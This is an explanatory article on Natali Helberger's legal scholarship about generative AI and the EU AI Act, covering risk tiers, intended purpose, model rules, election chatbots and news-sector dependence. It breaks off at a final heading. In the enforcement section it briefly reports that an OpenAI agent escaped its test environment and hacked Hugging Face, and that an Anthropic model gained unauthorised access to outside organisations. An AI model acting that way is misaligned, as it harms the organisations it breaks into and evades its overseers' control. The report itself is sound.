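# Natali Helberger on generative AI and the EU AI Act

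## Helberger's work and how the AI Act sorts risk

Natali Helberger is a distinguished professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam, with a focus on AI. She studies how digital technology changes the media and what the law should do for the people affected. Since early 2023 she has written repeatedly about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request) and about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In a February 2023 essay, she and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, argued that a law organised around each system's intended purpose would struggle with systems that have no particular purpose. Her later articles on elections, newsrooms and news readers also discuss the Act.

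### A media lawyer among social scientists

Helberger studied law at the Freie Universität Berlin and took her doctorate in Amsterdam. Her 2005 thesis, according to her author profile in Internet Policy Review, the journal that published the 2023 essay, dealt with conditional access in digital broadcasting, the encryption and decoder technology with which a pay-television company controls who can watch. She examined how this control affects competition, freedom of expression and the interests of viewers. She returns in her later work to similar situations, in which a company controls technology that other companies need to reach the public, and the public has little say over any of them. Her articles since then have covered smart televisions, political microtargeting, and the news recommenders of large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms.

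She sits on the board of directors of the Institute for Information Law (IViR), a research centre in the Amsterdam law faculty, and is a member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. She has also advised institutions whose rules she criticises. Her IViR profile, *Prof. dr. N. Helberger*, lists the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of Europe and UNESCO among the bodies she has advised, and she has chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on freedom of expression and digital technologies.

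Helberger does much of her research in large mixed teams. She co-founded the AI, Media and Democracy Lab, which brings together the University of Amsterdam, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. The Lab studies how AI is changing media and democracy, and works with media companies, civil society groups and the city of Amsterdam. According to a more recent profile in Internet Policy Review, she is also scientific director of AlgoSoc (Public Values in the Algorithmic Society), a ten-year programme with Dutch government funding. Its researchers, from Amsterdam, Utrecht, Delft, Tilburg and Rotterdam, study what happens to public values when algorithms are used in decisions in the media, the courts and health care.

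Helberger was working across disciplines before either of these. With Claes de Vreese, a communication scientist, she founded an Amsterdam programme on information and communication in the "data society", which also included philosophers, economists and computer scientists. A European Research Council grant paid for a team of lawyers, data scientists and journalism and communication scholars to study algorithmic news recommendations. This approach is practical because a lawyer can establish what a duty to label AI-generated text requires of a publisher, but it takes empirical research to find out whether readers learn anything they wanted to know from the label. Legislators often have to assume an answer to that question.

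### Four levels of risk

The AI Act follows what EU institutions call a risk-based approach, which imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies seldom have to calculate either to find out which rules apply to them, because the legislature did most of the ranking in advance by drawing up lists of uses.

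The highest risk tier consists of the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. In 2026 the legislature added to the list AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent.

Most of the Act is about the next class, high-risk systems. A system can enter this class by two routes. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Helberger's cases concern the second route. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data,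 keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they sell it. Organisations that use these systems have fewer duties, though some must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from these duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

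Article 50 requires transparency for uses where the main worry is deception. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk requirements, so the risk levels are less separate than the usual pyramid diagram suggests.

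The Act places few obligations on all other AI systems, from spam filters to most recommendation software, though other laws still apply. It sets a general duty to support AI literacy among staff and provides for voluntary codes of conduct.

### Why intended purpose matters

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Personal, non-professional use does not count, so a recruiter who consults a chatbot at work is a deployer, but a job-seeker who consults the same chatbot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act gives affected people some rights, including a right to complain to a supervisory authority, but its rules apply mostly to companies and public bodies.

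The provider sets an AI system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and the evidence for it is the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation.

The same language model could run three recruitment tools that the AI Act treats differently. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. One such tool compares each CV with the job description and returns a "top five". The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, classes it as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Software that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, because the candidate controls it and the employer never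 sees its advice. A system that only sorts incoming CVs into a searchable database falls within Annex III but qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

Now suppose the recruiter doesn't buy special software, but pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the five best. The applicants face much the same risks as before, including the risk that the model marks down women or people with disabilities. But how the law classifies the risk depends on how the provider has presented the chatbot.

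If the provider advertises the chatbot to personnel departments, recruitment is part of its intended purpose and the chatbot is high-risk. Classification is harder when a provider presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose when the provider's materials describe a broadly applicable system and do not consistently exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A prohibition in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes the prohibited use. Read literally, the guidelines would make many all-purpose chatbots high-risk. However, they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

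A provider can also keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding recruitment in all its materials. Responsibility may then move to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to help this new one with documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer could therefore have to produce a full compliance file for a chatbot that it did not build and whose provider need not help. It is hard to predict how often authorities will enforce these duties against ordinary employers.

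The same amending law goes beyond intended purpose in one place, its ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The ban covers systems that providers design to produce such material. It also covers systems intended for other purposes if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

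A chatbot is a system built on a model, with an interface and usually some filters. The Act treats systems and models separately. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different applications. It makes little sense to ask for the intended purpose of such a model, and the final text covers these models in a separate chapter.

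Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act adds further duties for models with systemic risk, a term it ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread at scale along the value chain, including harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

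These duties apply only to the model's provider. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a New Zealand government guide for exporters, notes that an organisation that merely uses a general-purpose model has no specific obligations in relation to it. Any duties a publisher or a personnel department has arise from its use of the system.

The split also affects who supervises. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the models. Since July 2026 it has also had exclusive authority over most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model, and over AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers. So the AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority would supervise a small firm that licenses the model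 and sells a CV-ranking tool, and the employer that buys the tool.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

The Commission designed the AI Act's risk categories before most people had used a generative system. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position six days later, on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. The Act has applied in stages since it entered into force, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, changed the dates of several stages.

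| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July |
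| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply, and so do the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions start to apply; generative systems that were on the market before August must now mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start to apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI in Annex I products |

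The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules for model providers had been law for a year before anyone could enforce them. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

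The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, summarises the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Under that proposal, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The adopted law omits that condition and uses only fixed dates.

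The legislature softened some of the Commission's other proposals. The Commission had wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty and to let providers skip registration when they decide for themselves that an Annex III system is not high-risk. Consumer organisations and data protection authorities objected to both. Under the final text, companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Providers must still register these Annex III systems, but with less information than before.

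The postponement also widens an older exception, which the adopted law ties to the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk rules applying, as long as the vendor does not significantly change its design.

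## The 2023 essay on ChatGPT and what the final law did with it

ChatGPT had been available for eleven weeks when Helberger and Diakopoulos published *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023). The EU institutions were still rewriting the draft Act. They had added a definition of general-purpose AI, and a week earlier the European Parliament had reportedly proposed expanding the list of high-risk uses to cover deepfakes and AI-written text that could pass for human writing. Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that a longer list would help, because they thought listing uses did not suit generative systems.

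### Two features and three problems

They named two features that set generative systems apart. These systems are not built for a fixed context, so the same chatbot can write poems, grade school essays and judge CVs. They can also spread very widely, because anyone with ordinary communication skills can instruct them and use the results.

The systems are hard to classify by risk because they have no fixed context. Under the draft, the risk class depended on the purpose the provider intended, but with ChatGPT the professional user chooses the purpose. Draft Article 4b extended the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that "may be used as" high-risk systems. This phrase could be read in two ways, and Helberger and Diakopoulos objected to both.

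It could mean that the duties begin only when someone uses the system in a high-risk area. By then it is too late, because any bias or unlawfully collected material is already in the model and passes to every product built on it. A school or bank that discovers such a bias usually can't retrain the model. The provider can, but draft Article 4c let providers opt out of the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. This left them with almost no legal incentive to think about safety from the start.

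The phrase could also mean that every generative system is high-risk, since somebody might always use it for hiring or policing. A company whose chatbot mostly plans holidays would then have to meet the full set of duties, and Helberger and Diakopoulos warned that this would be serious over-regulation. To avoid both outcomes, they proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties designed for general-purpose systems. The draft already had separate transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes.

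Such duties would have to cover what they call extraction fairness. This concerns the legal and moral objections to exploiting data on a large scale without its creators' knowledge, authorisation, acknowledgement or compensation. The draft's rules on training data mainly covered completeness, accuracy and bias. A data set can meet all of these standards and still consist of articles, photographs and personal posts that a company took without permission.

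The scale of use makes risks hard to predict. The Parliament's additions treated fake content as the main danger. Helberger and Diakopoulos pointed to other dangers that have little to do with authenticity, such as factual errors, people relying on a chatbot for legal advice, weak cybersecurity and regulators overwhelmed by the number of cases. They expected more to emerge as people tried the systems at school and at work. Because Annex III is difficult to change, they suggested giving providers of "very large" generative models a duty similar to Article 34 of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to check regularly for any actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and society.

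The third problem is that if the law does not fix a system's purpose, providers regulate much of its use through their contract terms and instructions. In early 2023 OpenAI's terms had their own category of "greater risk" uses, including therapy, coaching and news, some of which the draft Act did not rank as high-risk. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited far more than Article 5 did, including defamation and medical advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos found such rules useful but wanted regulators to examine whether terms and instructions are fair and adequate. A provider usually knows more and has more bargaining power than its customers, and it has reason to limit its own liability at their expense.

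### What the legislature adopted

The table compares the three proposals with the final Act.

| Proposal | Draft provision at issue | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate general-risk category | Articles 4b and 4c | Articles 51–56, on general-purpose models | Adopted for models, not for the systems built on them |
| Regular monitoring of systemic risk | Annex III | Articles 51, 52 and 55 | Adopted in part |
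| Scrutiny of contract terms and instructions | Article 4c | No equivalent; Article 25(2) contains a narrower opt-out | Left out |

None of this shows that the essay influenced the legislature. Several scholars were asking for specific rules at the time, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The Parliament put forward its own version in June 2023. Governments including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted it that autumn, and the final chapter is a compromise.

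Articles 51 to 56 apply whatever customers do with a model, so a provider can no longer opt out of them by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The essay was about systems, however, and whether a finished chatbot is high-risk still depends on its intended purpose. Article 25(2) also keeps a weaker opt-out for systems, through an exception for providers that rule out high-risk uses.

The Act only partly addresses extraction fairness. The public summary of training content required by Article 53(1)(d) may let creators find out whether a company used their work. The copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c) protects only rightsholders who have opted out, because EU copyright law otherwise generally lets companies mine publicly available works. Helberger explained in *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* (2024), an expert opinion for the Swiss Federal Media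 Commission, that a company must negotiate a licence only after an opt-out. The Act does not require companies to credit creators. Payment depends on private deals and lawsuits, which small publishers can rarely afford, and she noted that the Act does nothing to encourage collective solutions.

The rules on systemic risk are closer to the essay's proposal. Like the DSA, Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce such risks. It also requires adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). But the DSA's rules apply to companies based on their number of users, whereas the AI Act's depend mainly on a model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model using criteria in Annex XIII, including having at least 10,000 registered business users. Unlike the DSA, the Act gives outside researchers no right to access data, which Helberger lists among its gaps.

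A test of general capability may miss specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines seem to leave ESM3, a biology model that raises concerns about bioweapons, outside the systemic-risk class.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, this brings its search function, which has 159.1 million users, under the DSA's rules on risk assessment, independent audits and data access. The DSA, which the essay proposed as a model, therefore now applies to OpenAI, but only for search, which is one part of what people do with ChatGPT.

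The legislature did not adopt a general mechanism for checking whether a provider's contract terms are fair, although Article 53(1)(b) entitles companies that build on a model to certain technical information. In 2024 Helberger still counted this as a gap, citing clauses that let a provider change or end its service without warning, and bans on reverse engineering that hinder journalists who want to investigate the systems.

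### Light duties for most models

In the same opinion she found the general-purpose rules as a whole very light for most models. The Act does not require providers to test a model or reduce its risks unless the model has systemic risk. The Parliament had wanted providers to train and design their models with safeguards against output that breaks EU law, but negotiators dropped this requirement. Member states have little room to add such a duty, because the Act is a maximum harmonisation law, which prevents them from going further on matters it regulates.

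Helberger was thinking of media companies that have to choose a model. If a model complies with the Act, a publisher knows that certain documents exist, but it can't conclude that the provider used lawful and trustworthy data, or that anyone tested the model for harm to readers, except for the very largest models. She suggests that the largest models may therefore be more reliable and gain an advantage. That would defeat one purpose of the light rules, which was to help "European champions" compete.

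She gives no market data for this prediction. A model that passes tests for systemic risk can also still misquote a minister. Whether or not her prediction is right, she is correct that the chapter doesn't require anyone to look for risks in models below the systemic-risk threshold. This criticism goes further than the 2023 monitoring proposal, which covered only very large models, but it matches the essay's demand that providers consider safety from the start.

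Gstrein and colleagues judged the same rules more favourably. They saw a shift from reactive to proactive governance, in which elected legislators set definitions and binding principles instead of leaving a few powerful companies to steer the technology. But they found the criteria for systemic risk vague in one paragraph and overly precise in the next, and expected unelected officials to decide much of what the criteria mean. They also warned that weak enforcement would frustrate the public.

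The two assessments are compatible, since a legislature can act early and still require little of most companies. But "proactive" is generous for a chapter that took shape after ChatGPT's success. A Tech Policy Press article published shortly before enforcement began describes the process more exactly: the EU institutions adapted the draft during the negotiations, and only enforcement will show whether they did enough.

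### The code of practice and the first investigations

The code of practice turns the chapter's brief duties into detailed commitments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the code to 10 July 2025 and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July. The code is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers may comply in other ways.

The Commission can now fine providers, demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the code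 or met the aims of its three chapters by other means.

The first hard case is about testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

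Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the duties start too late to address dangers that arise in the laboratory. The essay raised a similar concern that high-risk duties would start too late to address faults in training data.

Staffing is another constraint. The EU's new enforcement team has 38 members, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

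### Beyond risk management

In June 2026 Helberger and Claes de Vreese published the study *Generative AI and Democracy* with eleven colleagues for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. They examine journalism, election campaigns and digital infrastructure, and conclude that making generative AI safe is not enough to protect democracy.

One reason is that harm can accumulate. A summary that omits a minority opinion or a picture that repeats a stereotype seldom violates anyone's rights by itself, but millions of similar outputs from a few widely used models can narrow public debate. Regulators who examine one application or one piece of content at a time are likely to miss this effect.

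Dependence is a separate problem that better testing of the model would not solve. Suppose a newspaper runs its research, translation and reader chatbot on one company's model. Even if the model is accurate and secure, the company can raise its prices or cut off access, and the newspaper may hesitate to investigate a supplier it can't replace.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must refrain from censorship, but they also have positive obligations to create conditions in which people can exercise their rights. Helberger and colleagues argue that these obligations could include supporting alternative digital infrastructure. The claim, which they word cautiously, extends older duties to protect journalists and media pluralism. In 2024 Helberger had called a human-rights approach less suitable for structural problems such as dependence on a few technology companies. The later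 study develops her position by putting more weight on freedom of expression as a protection for the press as an institution.

The study recommends that states promote "public interest innovation", in which the interests of society as a whole outweigh the purely economic interests of a handful of companies. In Venezuela, for example, journalists have used AI-generated presenters to keep reporting without exposing themselves to prosecution. States could support such work through procurement rules, shared public infrastructure, open data sets and funding for public service media.

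Helberger and colleagues acknowledge that there is little guidance on what the concept means, and ask the Council of Europe to provide some. A government that pays for newsrooms' technology might gain influence over them, so such funding would need safeguards for editorial independence.

They find a better basis for this approach in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, than in the AI Act. The Act grew out of product regulation and exposes rights and democracy to economic pressure because it has to balance them against the internal market and innovation. The convention makes human rights, democracy and the rule of law its central purpose. Like the Act, it requires risk management (Article 16), but it also calls for measures to overcome inequality (Article 10) and for public discussion of important questions about AI (Article 19).

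The convention is also more flexible, with no fixed list of high-risk uses. States decide case by case which measures a system needs. As Helberger pointed out in 2024, they must consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and, where appropriate, require testing of systems that the Act would leave alone. They may also adopt stricter rules for a particular sector, such as the media.

This flexibility also creates uncertainty. The convention places no direct duties on companies, and she warned that much would depend on the political will of individual states. The Act covers fewer problems, but it gives the Commission powers to inspect and fine model providers.

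The study's description of the technology is weaker than its legal analysis. Helberger and colleagues write that a language model predicts the next word without any understanding. They quote a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, published before ChatGPT, which describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Models do still produce text piece by piece, but we can't infer much from that about what they can accomplish. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had to get out of its test environment and then into another organisation's systems, and haphazard stitching is a poor explanation of how it managed that. The incident can't settle the philosophical question of whether the agent understood what it was doing.

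The legal argument does not depend on whether models understand words, because states would have the same positive obligations either way, and newspapers the same reasons to worry about dependence. More capable models might even deepen that dependence. The study's warnings about invented facts and lost minority views are tied to how models perform, so researchers would have to check them again with each new generation.

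## Who is responsible: an election campaign and a fictional news company

### Cooperative responsibility

Helberger was working on how to divide responsibility for technology years before ChatGPT. In *Governing online platforms*, Helberger, Pierson and Poell (2018) argue that some public values, such as diversity in the media, depend on several parties at once, so the law can't secure them by holding a single party to account. They propose "cooperative responsibility", in which platforms, users and governments each do the part they can.

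Existing law tended to look for one central actor. It treated an online platform either as a host, with limited liability for what users posted, or as an editor with full responsibility. Neither description fits Facebook well. Its users choose their friends and decide what to share, and its algorithms use those choices to select what each person sees. If someone's feed contains only one political viewpoint, both the user and the company have contributed to that. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who should answer for it.

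Helberger and colleagues divide responsibility according to what each party can do. Platforms are responsible for design, because their algorithms, buttons and reporting tools steer what people do. A platform could let users choose between recommendation methods, for example, or add a button that reads "I see this differently because…" next to "like". Users are responsible for what they share and how they treat others, but only if they have the knowledge and real alternatives to act differently. Governments explain what an abstract value such as diversity requires in practice, set targets, check whether platforms meet them and step in if they don't.

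To divide responsibility this way, the parties first define the values at stake in a sector, and each accepts that it has a role. They then discuss in public how to advance those values. Finally, they build the result into regulations, codes of conduct, terms of use and the technology.

One objection to shared responsibility is that the strongest party can escape it by pointing to the others. The taxi platform Uber, one of the paper's own cases, lends this some support. Uber insisted that it was a technology company, not a transport company, and denied most direct responsibility for how drivers treated passengers. Yet it controlled the drivers' work closely. They had fifteen seconds to accept a ride, without seeing the destination or the fare, and risked losing access to the app if they turned down too many. Uber also refused to tell New York City when and where it dropped off passengers,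 and withholding such data gave it leverage in negotiations with local governments. A company with this much control and leverage has little reason to agree to a fair division of responsibility.

Helberger and colleagues would reply that power brings responsibility, so a platform must create the conditions for responsible behaviour before anyone can fairly blame its users. They want governments to monitor the arrangement but also to give platforms some room to experiment, and they set no limit on how long that may last. Their proposal therefore depends on a government that is willing to impose a division of responsibility when negotiation fails. The AI Act imposes one but lets providers change it through their terms of use.

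### A party campaigns with a chatbot

Late in the negotiations on the AI Act, the legislature expanded the high-risk list in Annex III to include AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, the reason is the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy.

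In *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, Helberger and de Vreese (2024) examined what this would mean for a political party that campaigns with a general-purpose chatbot. They published the essay during the European Parliament elections of June 2024, when public discussion was mostly about deepfakes. The major AI companies had already promised, in a voluntary accord, to limit deceptive election content. The high-risk rules could go further, because they require a provider to look for every kind of risk, including adverts that discourage people from voting and mass-produced personalised political messages. The rules on training data might stop a provider from relying on forums where men are heavily overrepresented, or from leaving Russian and Chinese bot posts in the data.

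These safeguards are useful only if whoever bears each duty can perform it. If a campaign buys a tool designed for elections, the vendor is the provider and bears most of the duties. The political party, as the deployer, has to follow the vendor's instructions, train the people who supervise the tool, use suitable input data and report problems.

The party's duties change if it uses ChatGPT. In June 2024, according to Helberger and de Vreese, OpenAI's terms explicitly prohibited campaigning. A party that campaigned with ChatGPT anyway would take on the provider's duties under Article 25, as would an employer who ranked CVs with a chatbot whose terms exclude recruitment. The table lists the main duties in both situations.

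| Duty | Tool sold for campaigning | Chatbot whose provider excludes campaigning | Can the political party perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks throughout the system's life | Vendor | Political party | In part: it can monitor its own campaign, but not changes to the model |
| Ensuring the quality of training data | Vendor | Political party | No: it has no access to the data |
| Helping a new provider to comply | Does not arise | Nobody, if the exclusion is clear | No: it needs this help itself |
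| Training supervisors and choosing suitable input data | Political party | Political party | Yes |
| Assessing the model's systemic risks | Provider of the model | Provider of the model | Not its duty |

Helberger and de Vreese think it reasonable for a party to monitor the risks of its own campaign, since it knows which voters it is approaching and what it wants them to do. Data quality is different, because only the developer knows what is in the training data and can change it. OpenAI had ruled out campaigning, so it would not have to help, and the party would be left with a duty that only OpenAI could perform. Helberger and de Vreese call this outcome unfair. They also expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor parties, presumably because a rich party can pay for a purpose-built tool or for specialists.

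The last row of the table differs from their essay, which lists monitoring systemic risks among the duties that pass to the political party. Under the final Act, that duty belongs to the model's provider, whatever its customers do. OpenAI must still consider how its most capable models could harm democratic processes, even if it forbids using them for campaigning. This narrows the gap, but an assessment of a whole model is unlikely to reveal much about one party's campaign in one country.

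The party broke OpenAI's terms of use. There are still two arguments for holding OpenAI partly responsible and expecting it to help a customer even with a use it has forbidden. The first is that the people at risk are the voters, who never agreed to any terms. The second is that a prohibition takes a provider almost no effort if its chatbot still writes campaign messages for anyone who asks.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this problem. As described earlier, a line in the terms of use does not help a provider that otherwise promotes the forbidden use. The chapter on elections also considers how the chatbot behaves. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, explains that a general-purpose chatbot stays outside the high-risk class if it has sufficient safeguards, such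 as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral information about parties and procedures. Without such safeguards, the guidelines could treat it like a dedicated voting-advice tool. The company that built the chatbot would then be the provider of a high-risk system and would itself have to deal with the training data.

This division is better than the one in the 2024 essay because it gives the work to the company that can do it. However, EPD found the rule "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asked the Commission to state which safeguards are enough. In September it expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

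The draft is less strict about software used inside a campaign office. The Act exempts tools from its high-risk category if their output does not reach voters directly, and the draft applies this exemption to software that generates campaign material. A party that puts a persuasive chatbot on its website is using a high-risk system, but one whose staff ask a chatbot for two hundred versions of a leaflet may not be. Software that decides which voter receives which version is high-risk.

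Helberger had argued for a narrow reading of this exemption in her 2024 opinion for the Swiss media commission. A system that never communicates with voters can still shape a whole campaign by advising a party to frighten them or spread disinformation. She cited a Dutch television report in which chatbots had given such advice. EPD similarly wants the Commission to treat software that analyses voter data as high-risk when the results are used directly in attempts to influence voters.

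Article 25 can also affect a political party that follows all the rules. According to the European Commission, anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market may take on the provider's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently. A party that buys a campaign chatbot and puts its own name on it could therefore accidentally become the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibility along the value chain, which should cover how Article 25 applies in such cases.

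### FutureNewsCorp

Newsrooms also depend on technology that they don't control. Helberger explored where this might lead in *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news* (2024), which she calls a "legal fiction scenario", about the largest news company in Europe in 2043. She uses the story to imagine the draft AI Act's effects on the news sector, and to examine the role the legislature gives to standards bodies and how it divides responsibility between providers and professional users.

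Helberger concludes that a law of this kind can shift some of the power to decide what responsible use of AI means from regulators and editors to technology developers and standards bodies. This shift may change how the whole news sector is organised.

Harmonised standards are the legal route for such a transfer. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain how these work in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. EU product law sets goals, and technical standards describe how to reach them. The Commission asks one or more of three private European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write the standards. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A company may choose another method but has to prove that it is good enough, so the standards are nearly compulsory in practice, although formally voluntary. The Court of Justice has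 held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. A standards committee decides how to measure accuracy, and the provider builds a system that passes the test and writes instructions for using it. The professional user's main duty is to follow those instructions. Suppose an editor thinks a summary is inaccurate because it omits the main objection to a government plan, even though every sentence in it is true. If the committee has defined accuracy as the share of correct statements, the system complies with the standard. The editor can refuse to publish the summary, but she has no influence on how the provider tests the next version.

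It therefore matters who sits on these committees. According to Gornet and Maxwell, anyone can apply to join through a national standards body, but the expert's institution has to pay a membership fee. Many European standards also come from international bodies. Almost a third of CEN's publications originate at the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO), where industry is the largest group, and 73% of CENELEC's originate at its international counterpart. Industry experts know how products work, but they may steer standards to suit their employers. Helberger and other scholars also criticise the European bodies for lacking expertise in fundamental rights and democratic accountability.

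A scenario such as FutureNewsCorp can show that an outcome is compatible with the wording of a law, and it can draw attention to choices that look merely technical. It can't show how likely the outcome is or separate the effect of the Act from other causes. News companies might lose influence to their suppliers by 2043 even without the AI Act, because few of them can afford to build their own models.

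Helberger wrote about a draft of the Act, and the final version also makes one part of this route less important for newsrooms. The duty to follow a provider's instructions applies to high-risk systems, and the Act does not classify news production as high-risk, so the duty does not cover ordinary tools for writing or translating articles. Newsrooms may still encounter the standards indirectly, because the Act encourages organisations to apply some of the high-risk rules voluntarily.

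But developers can gain power even without high-risk rules. At a panel discussion in April 2024, summarised in AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024), Helberger said that the Act gives media organisations fewer legal requirements and fewer legal guarantees. They have to choose responsible systems themselves. A large publisher can ask its lawyers and engineers to examine a supplier, but a local paper will probably accept the supplier's description of its product and the kind of contract terms that Helberger and Diakopoulos had wanted regulators to check.

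Agnes Stenbom, who spoke for the industry on the same panel, warned that detailed requirements on what news companies must tell their readers could come close to regulating journalism. This is a serious concern because a state that defines responsible AI for newspapers could also influence what they print. Stricter rules for the companies that sell AI to newspapers would carry less of that risk, although a state could still try to influence the press through its suppliers.

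### The fundamental rights impact assessment

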